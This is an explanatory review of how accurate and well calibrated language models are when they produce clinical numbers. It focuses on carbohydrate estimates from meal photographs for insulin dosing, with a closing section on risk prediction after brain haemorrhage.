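# Language models as sources of clinical numbers: accuracy, calibration and the reporting of uncertainty

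## How a language model produces a clinical number, and what it means to check one

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and it can then answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People also ask them for clinical numbers, and the answers look like any other numbers on a chart. A parent might ask for the grams of carbohydrate in a child's dinner, a neurologist for a patient's risk of dying within a month, and a researcher for next month's blood count.

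Statisticians call estimating a quantity from other information *regression*, so a language model that does this is a *numerical regressor*. The single number it returns, without a range, is a *point estimate*. Checking the estimate means comparing it with the *ground truth*, which may be a weighed meal, a patient's death or survival, or a laboratory result.

### Reading, calculating and estimating

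A language model produces a clinical number by reading, calculating or estimating. When it reads, it finds a number already in the record, such as a heart rate that a nurse entered. When it calculates, it uses a known formula. Mean arterial pressure, for instance, is the lower blood pressure value plus a third of the difference between the lower and upper values, so 120/80 gives about 93. When it estimates, nobody has measured the quantity and no formula gives the answer. Anyone with the record and a calculator can check a reading or a calculation immediately, but an estimate can't be checked until the true value is known, which may never happen.

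A model can also misread a record or miscalculate from it, and those errors carry over into any estimate based on the record. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on the vital signs of 200 hospital patients, using a benchmark called ClinicNumRobBench. The benchmark presents the same measurements as a structured list, in one fixed sentence pattern, and in phrasing borrowed from real clinical notes. Most models found a requested value more than 85% of the time. GPT-5, a 2025 model since overtaken by newer ones, scored 97% on arithmetic from the structured list and 93.5% from the note-style text. Counting how many readings met a condition was much harder, with scores of 79% from the list and 62% from the note-style text. Abbreviations and missing units caused most of the drop. Errors in the converted texts may account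 for a few points of it, since a manual check of 100 found 96% correct.

Medical training did not prevent such errors. When given the structured list, MediPhi, a small model adapted for medicine, got 22% of the arithmetic right, while the general model it was based on got 76% right.

### How a number comes out of a language model

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. (Some models store several digits as one token, which changes the bookkeeping but not the principle.) The probability of a two-digit number is the product of two steps:

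P(55) = P(first digit is 5) × P(second digit is 5, given that the first is 5)

For numbers of a fixed length, these products add up to one over all the values the model could write. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sets this out formally. The products therefore form a probability distribution over values, and each answer is one draw from it.

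In an invented example, a model estimates the grams of carbohydrate in a photographed meal. The first digit is 6 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. If it is 6, the second digit is 0 with probability 0.3, or any one of the digits 1 to 7 with probability 0.1 each. If it is 5, the second digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1. The most probable answer is therefore 55 g, with a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.18 for 60 g. But software that picks the more probable digit at each step gives 60 g, and the mean of the whole distribution is 59.8 g. A user who sees "60 g" cannot tell which of these rules produced it, or whether the alternatives were 59 and 61 or 30 and 90.

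In real answers, the length of the number is also open, so an answer that starts with 4 can still become 4, 45 or 450. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, point out that the decimal point and the end of the number often come late as the model writes. They drew 100 answers from the model to see the distribution for a single input.

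A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token. At zero it always takes the most probable one, but the answer often still varies between runs because servers process requests in batches, and the batching slightly alters the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of one large open model at temperature zero. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, setting the temperature to zero still greatly reduces the variation and confines what remains to places where two options are almost tied.

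How often repeated calls give inconsistent results on health data depends heavily on the model. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict which students would screen positive on a depression scale, based on their answers to other questionnaires. When they repeated the calls for 2,258 students, a GPT model gave inconsistent results in 23.6% of cases and a Gemini model in 1.5%. Setting the temperature to zero did not clearly fix the GPT model's inconsistency in a subset of 400.

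When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its answers also vary because an early difference in wording can change all the text that follows. By the time the model reaches the number, the preceding text may have almost determined it. The digit probabilities then make the answer look far more certain than it is across repeated runs.

Even a perfect view of the distribution would not show how likely a number is to be correct, because the distribution describes text. A probability of 0.36 on 55 means that about 36 answers in 100 would read "55" when the software samples from the model's probabilities unaltered. The proportion of such meals that really contain 55 g may differ, because nothing in training on ordinary text forces the two to agree. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025) makes this point in its subtitle, "next-word probability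 is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before any test result comes in.

### Ways of getting an estimate

The simplest method is to ask once and take the number. The obvious refinement is to ask many times and average. If a model's answers to one question have mean μ and variance σ², and the truth is y, then the expected squared error of an average of m independent answers is

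(μ − y)² + σ²/m

Averaging more answers shrinks the last term but doesn't change the first. If the meal in the invented example actually contains 80 g, the average of a thousand answers will still be about 60 g, or about 20 g too low.

Where the provider reveals token probabilities, a researcher can read them directly instead of sampling. For a yes-or-no event, the researcher can offer the model "A" for yes and "B" for no and use the probability of "A" as the risk, which takes little computation. Token probabilities carry information that stated confidence lacks. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compared the two on American medical exam questions, scoring how well each separated right answers from wrong ones on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4o, token probability scored 0.87 and stated confidence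 0.70. These scores measure how well each method ranks answers by reliability. They do not show that an answer with a token probability of 90% is right 90% of the time.

Another option is to put worked examples into the prompt, listing several past patients with their known values before the new patient. Using the model without examples or extra training is called *zero-shot*. An early paper, *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024), reported that general language models could do regression from examples in the prompt alone. Several generations of models have come out since, but later clinical work took up the method. On two sets of hospital data, *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025) found that examples improved the predictions of older GPT models in all but one of the combinations tested, though conventional models trained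 on local data still did better.

Fine-tuning trains the model itself further on cases with known answers. The standard training objective suits numbers poorly because it ignores how close a wrong answer is to the right one. If the right answer is 1.0, it penalises 0.9 and 0.1 simply as wrong text. Su and Lease (2026), in *RELISH*, compared this and other methods using four open models of moderate size and six datasets, none of them clinical. The tasks were to score the similarity of two sentences, the quality of a translation and the quality of computer code.

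| Method | Correlation with the true score (×100) | Root mean squared error, as % of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| One stated number, zero-shot | 55.0 | 25.1 |
| One stated number, 128 examples in the prompt | 52.3 | 22.2 |
| Estimate from sampled answers | 56.0 | 25.5 |
| One stated number after fine-tuning | 57.2 | 18.9 |
| Fine-tuning that penalises numerical distance | 66.1 | 15.7 |
| Separate numerical output added to the model (RELISH) | 72.9 | 12.6 |

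Combining sampled answers barely changed the results, as the formula above would suggest for a model whose main error is bias. Providing examples and ordinary fine-tuning both cut the error noticeably but hardly changed the correlation, which even fell with examples. A plausible reading is that they mostly taught the models where scores tend to lie on the scale, and much less about which cases score higher than others. Su and Lease's own method gave the best result, but it requires access to the model's internals and many labelled cases, and someone using a chatbot has neither.

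Castelli, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting neuropsychiatric fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease using patients' own words*, combined examples with averaging to estimate patients' mood. They recorded 33 people with Parkinson's disease answering "How do you feel right now?", once after a night without medication and once after a dose. Software transcribed the answers and translated them into English. The patients also filled in a questionnaire that scores mood from 0 (very low) to 60 (very high), which served as the ground truth. For each recording, the small open model Gemma-2 9B received the most similar transcripts from other patients, together with their scores, and estimated the patient's score. The researchers averaged its answers to nine paraphrases of the prompt. Choosing similar transcripts instead of random ones reduced the errors and sharply reduced the spread between repeated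 estimates.

The model's average error was 8.1 points, against 8.7 for a random forest, a conventional machine-learning method. With only 66 recordings, and with the number of examples apparently tuned on the same patients, the 0.6-point difference is weak evidence that the model is better. The published scores averaged 48.2 on medication and 17.2 off it, with standard deviations of 8.7 and 12.0. Always guessing the average for the patient's medication state would have given a root mean squared error of about 10.5, compared with the model's 10.6. Most of the model's success probably came from distinguishing medicated from unmedicated recordings, which it did with 98% accuracy when given that task.

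### Measuring the error

For a quantity such as grams or a score, the error of an estimate is the estimate minus the true value. *Bias* is the average error, and *mean absolute error* is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. If a model estimates two 50 g meals at 40 g and 60 g, its bias is zero and its mean absolute error is 10 g. *Root mean squared error*, used above, is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight. A constant bias is easy to subtract once someone has measured it, but subtracting it does not reduce the scatter in the errors.

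A risk has to be checked differently, across a group of patients, because the outcome for one patient is either yes or no. If a model gives a patient a 30% risk of death and the patient dies, the estimate may still have been good.

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks patients by risk. If every patient who had the event is paired with every patient who did not, the AUC (also written AUROC) is the share of pairs in which the patient with the event got the higher risk. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The C-index applies the same idea when the time until the event matters. *Calibration* is how closely the stated risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the event.

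A model can do superbly on one and terribly on the other. Here are ten invented patients:

| Patient | Died? | Model's risk | The same risk divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.90% |
| 2 | Yes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 3 | Yes | 80% | 0.80% |
| 4 | No | 75% | 0.75% |
| 5 | No | 70% | 0.70% |
| 6 | No | 65% | 0.65% |
| 7 | No | 60% | 0.60% |
| 8 | No | 55% | 0.55% |
| 9 | No | 50% | 0.50% |
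| 10 | No | 45% | 0.45% |

The model ranks all 21 pairs correctly, so the AUC is exactly 1. But its average predicted risk is 67.5%, and only 30% of the patients died. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 40% would treat all ten. Dividing every risk by 100 leaves the AUC at 1, but the same doctor would then treat nobody. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use this division in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* to show why the AUC alone is not enough to judge a model.

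The *Brier score* reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the risk, written as a fraction, and the outcome, written as 1 or 0, so a lower score is better. The model's risks score 0.27 and the divided ones score 0.29. Giving all ten patients the same 30% risk would score 0.21, which is better than either, even though both sets of risks rank the patients perfectly.

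Two further numbers say what kind of miscalibration a model has. Both use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and both come from fitting the line

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the model's risk

The *calibration intercept* is a when b stays fixed at 1. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means that the risks are too high overall. For the model in the table it is about −1.8, so every patient's odds would have to shrink to about a sixth. The *calibration slope* is b when the fit is free to choose it, and its ideal value is 1. Below 1, the risks are too extreme. With an intercept of zero and a slope of 0.5, patients given 90% have the event 75% of the time, and patients given 10% have it 25% of the time. (The table has no usable slope, since with a perfect ranking a steeper line always fits better.)

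Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, its AUC of 0.91 and slope of 0.93 were both good, but its intercept of 0.81 showed that it underestimated risk, and 23% more of the tumours were malignant than it predicted. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's outputs using cases with known outcomes, can correct this kind of error but does not improve how the model ranks patients by risk.

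### Three ranges around an estimate

When estimates come with ranges, we should also measure *coverage*, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the range. If a model gives 95% intervals for 100 meals and 70 of the weighed values fall inside them, coverage is 70%. Coverage means little unless we also know how wide the intervals are, because a range of 0 to 500 g would contain the true value for almost any dinner.

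Before measuring coverage, one has to know what the range was meant to contain. Suppose a model estimates a meal at 50 g, and 95 of 100 repeated answers fall between 48 and 52 g. That range describes run-to-run variation, the spread of repeated answers. It cannot show how far the answers are from the true value, because it was calculated without weighing any food.

Suppose somebody has weighed 196 similar meals and found that the model's estimates were 5 g too high on average, with errors that had a standard deviation of 14 g. If the errors follow a bell curve, subtracting 5 g from the model's estimate and allowing 1.96 standard deviations either way gives a range of roughly 18 to 72 g. This range is a *prediction interval*, which should contain the true value for one new meal 95% of the time. Conformal prediction, a method that sets the width from held-out cases, can produce such an interval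 without assuming a bell curve.

The same 196 meals also give an estimate of the bias, or average error. The standard error of that estimate is 14/√196, or 1 g, so a 95% *confidence interval* for the bias runs from about 3 to 7 g. Weighing four times as many meals would halve the width of that interval but leave the prediction interval about the same. The ranges 48 to 52 g, 18 to 72 g and 3 to 7 g all come from one model and one kind of meal, and a person choosing an insulin dose needs the widest, the prediction interval of 18 to 72 g.

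Papers don't label ranges consistently. Piskorz and colleagues, for example, use "confidence intervals" for ranges that describe the spread of a model's own answers. For a yes-or-no outcome, a prediction interval is useless, so the range is given for the risk itself. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of CRASH, a conventional calculator for head injuries. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it returns a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval reflects how much the 59% might have changed if the developers had built the calculator from a different sample of patients. Such intervals can be very wide. When Riley and colleagues built a model for deaths after a heart attack from only 500 patients, one person's estimated risk of 24% had an interval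 of about 8% to 58%.

They derived that range by resampling the patients and refitting the model 10,000 times, which is impractical for a large language model. Asking the finished model the same question 10,000 times would not measure the same uncertainty, because every answer comes from the same training. The other method Riley and colleagues describe needs only the model's outputs and the patients' outcomes. The evaluator groups patients to whom the model gave similar risks, calculates the share who had the event, and puts a confidence interval around that share. In their example, a breast cancer model's estimate of 80% corresponded to an actual risk of recurrence between 78% and 100% for the group. A narrow interval requires many patients. Three deaths among ten patients, as in the table above, are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

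## Estimating carbohydrates from a meal photograph to set an insulin dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin of their own, so they inject it or wear a pump. Before a meal they estimate its carbohydrate and divide by a personal figure, the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio:

units of insulin = grams of carbohydrate ÷ grams that one unit covers

At a ratio of 1:10, one unit of insulin covers 10 g of carbohydrate, so a 60 g meal needs 6 units. The same meal needs 7.5 units at 1:8 and 4 units at 1:15. People usually also adjust the dose for their current blood glucose, but that adjustment doesn't depend on the meal. An error in the carbohydrate estimate causes a proportional error in the dose. Overestimating a meal by 20 g at 1:10 adds 2 units too many, which can push blood glucose dangerously low (hypoglycaemia). Underestimating the meal leaves blood glucose too high. The problem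 remains with most automated pumps because they still need the user to enter the carbohydrate, as *App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes* points out.

Small errors in estimating carbohydrates do little harm. *Nutrition education to type 1 diabetes patients* cites one study in which errors of 10 g either way made no significant difference to glucose after meals, and another in which errors of 20 g made it worse. For a patient who takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, those errors change the dose by 1 and 2 units.

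### Thirteen photographs and 26,904 queries

Tim Street, who writes about diabetes technology, tested how much a model's carbohydrate estimate changes when the photograph and the question stay the same. He announced the results on 15 April 2026 in a Diabettech blog post, *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*. He sent 13 phone photographs of real meals to four models, with a prompt adapted from iAPS, an open-source automated insulin delivery system. According to his preprint, each model received each photograph between 495 and 561 times, making 26,904 queries in total. The temperature, which controls randomness, was 0.01, almost the lowest setting.

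His main measure was the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the repeated answers as a percentage of their mean. He also converted the gap between the lowest and highest answers into units of insulin, at 1 unit per 10 g of carbohydrate.

| Model | Median CV over the 13 photographs | Median gap, lowest to highest | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 units | 13.6 units |
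| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 units | 16.6 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 2.9 units | 16.2 units |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 units | 42.9 units |

The largest gap was for a photograph of a restaurant paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ranged from 55 to 484 g of carbohydrate. The same photograph could therefore have led to an insulin dose of 5.5 units or 48.4 units.

These gaps are wider than a typical user would see, because the gap between the lowest and highest answers grows with the number of tries. If the answers follow a bell curve, the lowest and highest of 500 lie about two and a half times as far apart as the lowest and highest of five. The CV is a better measure of typical variation. For a meal that a model puts at 60 g on average, a CV of 11% means that about 95% of answers fall between 47 and 73 g, or 4.7 and 7.3 units of insulin. Answers near the ends of that range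 still differ enough from the average to matter, and the user sees only one answer.

Only five of the 13 photographs had a strong reference value for carbohydrate. Street had packet labels for the bread in two of these meals, a cheese sandwich and a soup, and weighed portions for the other three, a Bakewell tart, a cookie and a breakfast burrito. He estimated the portions for three more photographs and judged everything by eye for a plate of churros. He had no reference value for the paella or the other three restaurant dishes, so their photographs can be used to measure how much the estimates vary, but not their error.

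On those five, none of Claude's answers would have caused a dosing error above 2 units, compared with 37% of GPT-5.4's and 12% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12% of answers would have caused an error above 5 units, which Street treats as the threshold for severe hypoglycaemia. That model's worst answer would have led to a dose 11.3 units too high for a meal containing 34 g of carbohydrate.

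Each percentage comes from roughly 2,500 queries but only five foods, with about a fifth of the queries for each food. GPT-5.4 overestimated the cheese sandwich by 34 g on average, so that sandwich alone could account for up to 20 of the model's 37 percentage points. Five other foods might give quite different percentages, so Street's evidence about how often the models are wrong is much weaker than his evidence about how much they vary.

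### The cheese sandwich

The cheese sandwich had two slices of thick white bread, each with 20 g of carbohydrate according to the packet. Cheese adds almost none, so the reference is 40 g. Claude and both Gemini models estimated about 28 g. Claude's 510 estimates had a CV of 0.3%, a standard deviation of less than 0.1 g.

If an app developer turned those 510 answers into a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, the interval would run from 27.8 to 28.2 g and miss the true value by almost 12 g. A confidence interval for Claude's average answer would be even narrower, extending less than a hundredth of a gram either side. Both intervals describe Claude's answers correctly, but neither is a prediction interval for the sandwich's carbohydrate content, because no measurement of the bread went into them.

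At a ratio of 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, the error makes the dose 1.2 units too low. One such lunch would probably do no harm, but someone who ate it every day would be 1.2 units short every day.

Comparing Claude with the two Gemini models would not have exposed the error, since all three agreed. The mean of all four models is 39.5 g, close to the correct 40 g, but only because GPT-5.4's large overestimate (it averaged 74 g) cancelled the other three models' smaller underestimates. Street describes GPT-5.4's answers as highly variable, but a 95% interval built from them would include 40 g only if their standard deviation were at least 17 g, a CV of 23%.

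An answer of 28 g would be right for two slices with 14 g of carbohydrate each, so the three models may have mistaken thick bread for ordinary bread. Portion size is known to be hard to judge from a photograph. *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets* (2026) explains that a single image doesn't determine the food's volume, that density varies between foods, and that mixed dishes hide some of their ingredients. In its tests, a model could still rank portions of an unfamiliar food by size, though counting the food's pixels worked just as well. The gram estimates were off by a different factor for each new food, so a user can't correct them by adding 12 g, or 40%, to everything.

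Tests with more meals than the single sandwich show the same combination of stable answers and large errors. *Validity and Reliability of Photo-Based AI Estimates of Meal Calories and Macronutrients*, a poster about 20 weighed meals, reports that agreement between repeated answers ranged from 0.895 to 0.956, where 1 is perfect, but that the errors for individual meals were considerable.

*Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026) tested much newer models on meal photographs from a feeding trial, but it measured energy, not carbohydrate. In a repeat test on 100 meals, two answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 about the same meal differed on average by 11.4% of the true value, while a single answer was wrong by about 29%. The differences between repeated answers therefore did not reveal most of the error. All eight models underestimated the weight of food eaten, by between 12% and 37%. Haiku's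 average absolute error in weight was 37.9% and its bias was −36.7%, so nearly all of its error was underestimation.

### Asking three to five times

Street advises users to ask three to five times and look at the spread. This would not have revealed Claude's 12 g bias on the sandwich, because five answers would typically span about 0.2 g, which a user would reasonably find reassuring. Averaging the answers would not remove the bias either.

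Street later ran almost the same check on Carbetic, an app that estimates portions from three photographs taken at different angles. In Diabettech's *Why is the cheese sandwich the downfall of AI carb counting*, he reports that five estimates for a cheese sandwich ranged from about 16 to 22 g, which he judged significantly too low. Across the small set of foods he tried, the app's estimates averaged 17 g too low, nearly three times the 6 g spread of the sandwich estimates. He calls the test unscientific, but it shows how the advice can fail in ordinary use.

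Repeating the question protects against stray answers if the user takes the median. Suppose that 12% of a model's answers for some meal are dangerously high and the rest are fine. A single query gives a dangerous dose 12% of the time, the median of three queries 4% of the time, and the median of five 1.4% of the time.

But Street's figure of 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is pooled over five foods. It could also be 12% if 60% of the answers for one food were dangerously high and none of the answers for the other four were. For that one food, the median of five answers would be dangerously high 68% of the time, which is worse than asking once. Neither the pooled figure nor anything a user can see at the table shows whether the dangerous answers are concentrated in one food.

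A wide spread is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a narrow one is not evidence that the estimate is accurate. Street warns that a model giving the same wrong answer 500 times is no more trustworthy than one whose answers vary. In the same post, however, he calls the spread the only reliable signal of uncertainty, and the sandwich example is evidence against this.

### Confidence scores

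Street's prompt also asked for a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every food item, and the models always supplied one. In this test, the scores would not have helped an app hold back doubtful estimates, because they had little relation to accuracy. The average score was 0.78 for GPT-5.4, 0.80 for Claude and 0.91 for both Gemini models. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.01 for Claude and between −0.11 and −0.17 for the others, so confidence accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

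Claude gave a confidence score of about 0.80 for both the cookie, where its average error was 1.9 g, and the sandwich, where it was 12 g. Its estimates were off by an average of 17.3 g when its score was above 0.85, compared with 9.1 g when it was lower. Street concludes that the score is actively misleading, but it is safer to conclude that it gave no usable warning, because only nine photographs had a reference value and one or two dishes repeated 500 times could produce the difference.

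The confidence scores may partly reflect how easily the model recognises a dish. Claude's lowest average, 0.65, was for the churros, which it misidentified more than any other food. Its highest, 0.92, was for a crema catalana, which it always called crème brûlée, a similar dessert. Recognising bread is much easier than judging how thick the slices are, so a score for the item "bread" does not necessarily indicate how accurate the estimate in grams is.

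### Two photographs of the same meal

Street kept each photograph fixed, but in real use the photograph changes too, since people hold the phone and arrange the plate differently. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, separated the two sources of variation. They used 20 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same meal. Ten pairs differed in camera viewpoint and ten in the arrangement of the dishes. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 about each photograph 60 times.

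Call the photographs A and B. An answer for A is Y_A = μ_A + ε_A, where μ_A is the model's average answer for that photograph and ε_A is a random part that averages zero. The same goes for B. The difference between one answer for each is

D = (μ_A − μ_B) + (ε_A − ε_B)

Squaring D and taking the average removes the cross terms, because the random parts average zero and the requests are independent. What remains is

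E[D²] = (μ_A − μ_B)² + Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B)

The squared gap between the averages measures sensitivity to the photograph, and the two variances measure run-to-run variation.

In an invented example, the model's estimates for the same meal average 50 g from a photograph taken from above and 62 g from one taken from the side, with a standard deviation of 4 g for each. An answer from one photograph typically differs from an answer from the other by about 13 g, the square root of 12² + 4² + 4². Asking about each photograph a thousand times and averaging the answers would remove almost all the run-to-run variation, but the 12 g gap would remain, and reducing the effect of viewpoint would take more photographs.

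GPT-5.1's estimates varied more overall than those of the older GPT-4o. The two models showed similar variation when given the same photograph repeatedly, but GPT-5.1's estimates differed more between photographs of the same meal. Changing the viewpoint affected them about as much as rearranging the dishes. For both models, estimates of carbohydrate and protein varied less than those of fibre and salt, which are hard to see in a picture. GPT-5.1's greater variation between photographs is another limit on Street's advice, since sending the same photograph five times would not reveal it.

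The formula does not include the true carbohydrate content, so if both averages were 30 g too low, μ_A − μ_B and everything else in it would be the same. The method therefore measures precision, meaning how closely estimates agree with each other, and provides very little information about accuracy. It can give a minimum error but not a maximum. For example, one meal cannot contain both 50 and 62 g, so at least one of the two averages must be wrong by 6 g or more. Wang and colleagues say plainly that they did not compare any estimates with true values, but their chart labels the range of repeated answers a "95% prediction interval", which a reader could easily mistake for a range that should contain the true value.

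In an earlier study, *Using One-Shot Prompting of Non-Fine-Tuned Commercial Artificial Intelligence to Assess Nutrients*, Ji, Waki and colleagues compared GPT-4o's estimates for 22 photographed Japanese meals with weighed food records and found poor performance overall.

Lane and Waki hold equity in WaShiLa Health, a start-up that wants to sell this technology, and serve as its chief technology officer and chief operating officer. Wang declares no conflict. The findings do little to promote the unmodified models, but a company in this field might well sell the remedies the paper suggests for further study, such as outputs that include uncertainty.

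### Typed meals with known weights

Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*. They wrote out 124 meals with exact quantities, such as 80 g of whole wheat pasta with 10 g of olive oil, and typed them into four chatbots in late 2025. Two paediatric diabetologists and a nutritionist together calculated the reference values from American and Italian food tables. ChatGPT-5.0's estimates were off by 2.7 g on average, and 98.4% were within 10 g.

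Zagaroli and colleagues mainly tested whether each chatbot was equivalent to the clinicians within 5%. The clinicians' average was 33.7 g, so the margin was about ±1.7 g. To pass, a chatbot's 90% confidence interval for the average difference from the clinicians had to lie entirely inside that margin. ChatGPT passed, with an average 0.3 g below the clinicians' and an interval of about −0.9 to 0.3 g, according to the published figures. Gemini and DeepSeek passed only with a wider margin of 10%, and Claude failed with both margins.

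This kind of equivalence test assesses the average error over many meals, but a person doses for one meal at a time. A model that overestimated half of all meals by 20 g and underestimated the other half by 20 g would pass the 5% test with about 400 meals. The limits of agreement are more useful for dosing. They are the average error plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, and should contain about 95% of individual errors. For ChatGPT they ran from −7.8 to 7.2 g, which is good by any standard in this section. Gemini's ran from −21.9 to 18.2 g, or about 2 units of insulin in either direction at 1 unit per 10 g, although its average estimate was only 1.8 g too low and it had passed the 10% test.

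The models differed more on large meals. For the roughly two dozen meals with more than 50 g of carbohydrate, ChatGPT's estimates were off by more than 10 g in 4.2% of cases, compared with 29.2% each for Gemini and DeepSeek and 45.8% for Claude.

The meal descriptions explain much of the difference from Street's results because they include weights. Given the weights, the model mostly has to look up each food in a table and multiply, which is closer to calculation than to estimation. Misjudging the thickness of the bread probably caused the sandwich error, and the model doesn't need to judge thickness when the user types "80 g".

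Zagaroli and colleagues also kept only one answer per meal and acknowledge that they therefore could not detect variation between runs. Their reference values came from the same kind of food tables that the prompt told the chatbots to use. Agreement therefore shows that ChatGPT can reproduce a clinician's calculation, which is useful, but nobody measured the carbohydrate in the food. *Assessing Carbohydrate Counting Accuracy* notes that the "real" carbohydrate content in such studies is typically itself an estimate by experienced specialists.

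The products rank in opposite orders in the two studies. Claude was the most consistent in Street's test but the least accurate in Zagaroli's, while ChatGPT did badly on Street's five foods and best on Zagaroli's typed meals. The studies used different versions and different tasks, so neither ranking is much help in choosing a chatbot now.

Carbohydrate estimates from photographs are not always poor. In *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*, a dietitian weighed 150 food items from Singapore's food courts, homes and shops. ChatGPT-5's estimates were off by 8.7 g on average, and those of NutriDish, a dedicated system, by 5.9 g. Epocrates' *AI calorie-counting apps miss a third of meal calories* (2026) summarises a US National Institutes of Health test of four photo apps. The apps missed about a third of the energy in weighed meals, but two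 of them had no significant carbohydrate error on average, though they could still make large errors on single meals.

### How accurately people count

People who don't use a model have to estimate the carbohydrates themselves. In *Carbohydrate Estimation Accuracy of Two Commercially Available Smartphone Applications* (2024), 53 people with type 1 diabetes estimated the carbohydrates in meals from a hospital kitchen without help. They then tried SNAQ, an app that measures the portion, and Calorie Mama, which assumes a standard portion that the user can adjust. *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations* compared 19 people's estimates with those from GoCARB, another app that estimates portions.

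| Who or what estimated | What they had to go on | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.0 | Typed meals with weights | 2.7 g |
| ChatGPT-5 | Photographs of 150 foods in Singapore | 8.7 g |
| GoCARB | Phone images of meals | 12.3 g |
| SNAQ | Phone images of hospital meals | 13.1 g |
| 53 people with type 1 diabetes | The hospital meals themselves | 21 g |
| Calorie Mama | Phone images of hospital meals | 24 g |
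| 19 people with type 1 diabetes | The meals in the GoCARB study | 27.9 g |

The studies used different meals, so only comparisons within one study are fair. GoCARB's advantage over its 19 users was statistically significant, but SNAQ's may not be, since the published P values are above 0.05. Still, an average human error of more than 20 g is large enough to worsen glucose control, and a model with an average error of 9 g on similar meals would be an improvement.

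People do better in some studies. *A Comparative Study on Carbohydrate Estimation* cites one in which 50 adults were off by 20% on average, compared with 71% for the hospital meals. Familiar food may be part of the reason. Large meals are hard for people as well as chatbots. *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Roversi, Vettoretti and colleagues, 2020) analysed patients' counts for 692 meals and found larger errors for larger meals.

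Street did not ask anyone with diabetes to estimate the carbohydrates in his 13 photographs, and a reader commenting on Diabettech objected that nobody can call the models unsafe without that comparison. Someone, apparently Street, replied that people are known to be inaccurate but generally give a much narrower spread of estimates. The app studies offer little support for that. In the GoCARB study, people's errors reached 200 g. In the hospital study, the consistency of errors did not differ significantly between people and apps. But nobody in either study was asked to estimate the same plate repeatedly, so the claim could still be right.

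A fair test would use weighed meals, show people and models the same view of each meal, ask both the same question more than once, and report the individual errors.

### The DTN-UK statement

Street's post says that the Diabetes Technology Network UK (DTN-UK) had declared that general language models must "never" serve as "autonomous advisory calculators" for insulin delivery, and it presents his data as the evidence base for that declaration. The network's *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, contains no such sentence. It says that these models "cannot safely provide definitive medical advice or insulin dosing recommendations", but that they have potential as supplementary tools, including for a first carbohydrate estimate from a photograph. Street is the statement's named author and sits on the network's committee as an "expert by experience", so the statement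 and the preprint shouldn't count as two independent judgements.

The statement makes nine policy points. It tells clinicians to warn people against relying on AI for urgent insulin decisions, and calls for review of any change to a dose or pump setting that a model suggests. None of the nine points mentions repeating the question. One says that more specific information, such as the weight of the food, makes the models significantly more accurate, which fits the results for typed meals. Another tells people to check a model's output against reliable real-world data, such as the bread packet in the case of the cheese sandwich.

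## Estimating the risk of death or complications after a brain haemorrhage

A predicted risk of death can only be checked across a group of patients, whereas weighing a single meal can show that a carbohydrate estimate is wrong. After a brain haemorrhage, doctors use such risks to decide how closely to watch a patient and what to tell the family. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* (2026) points out that good discrimination is not enough for the conversation with the family and that calibration matters too.

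In two studies from 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT for percentage risks in patients with bleeding in or around the brain. It ranked the patients by risk moderately well in both studies. Its percentages were close to the actual rates in one study but far too high in the other, where the researchers did not check for this.

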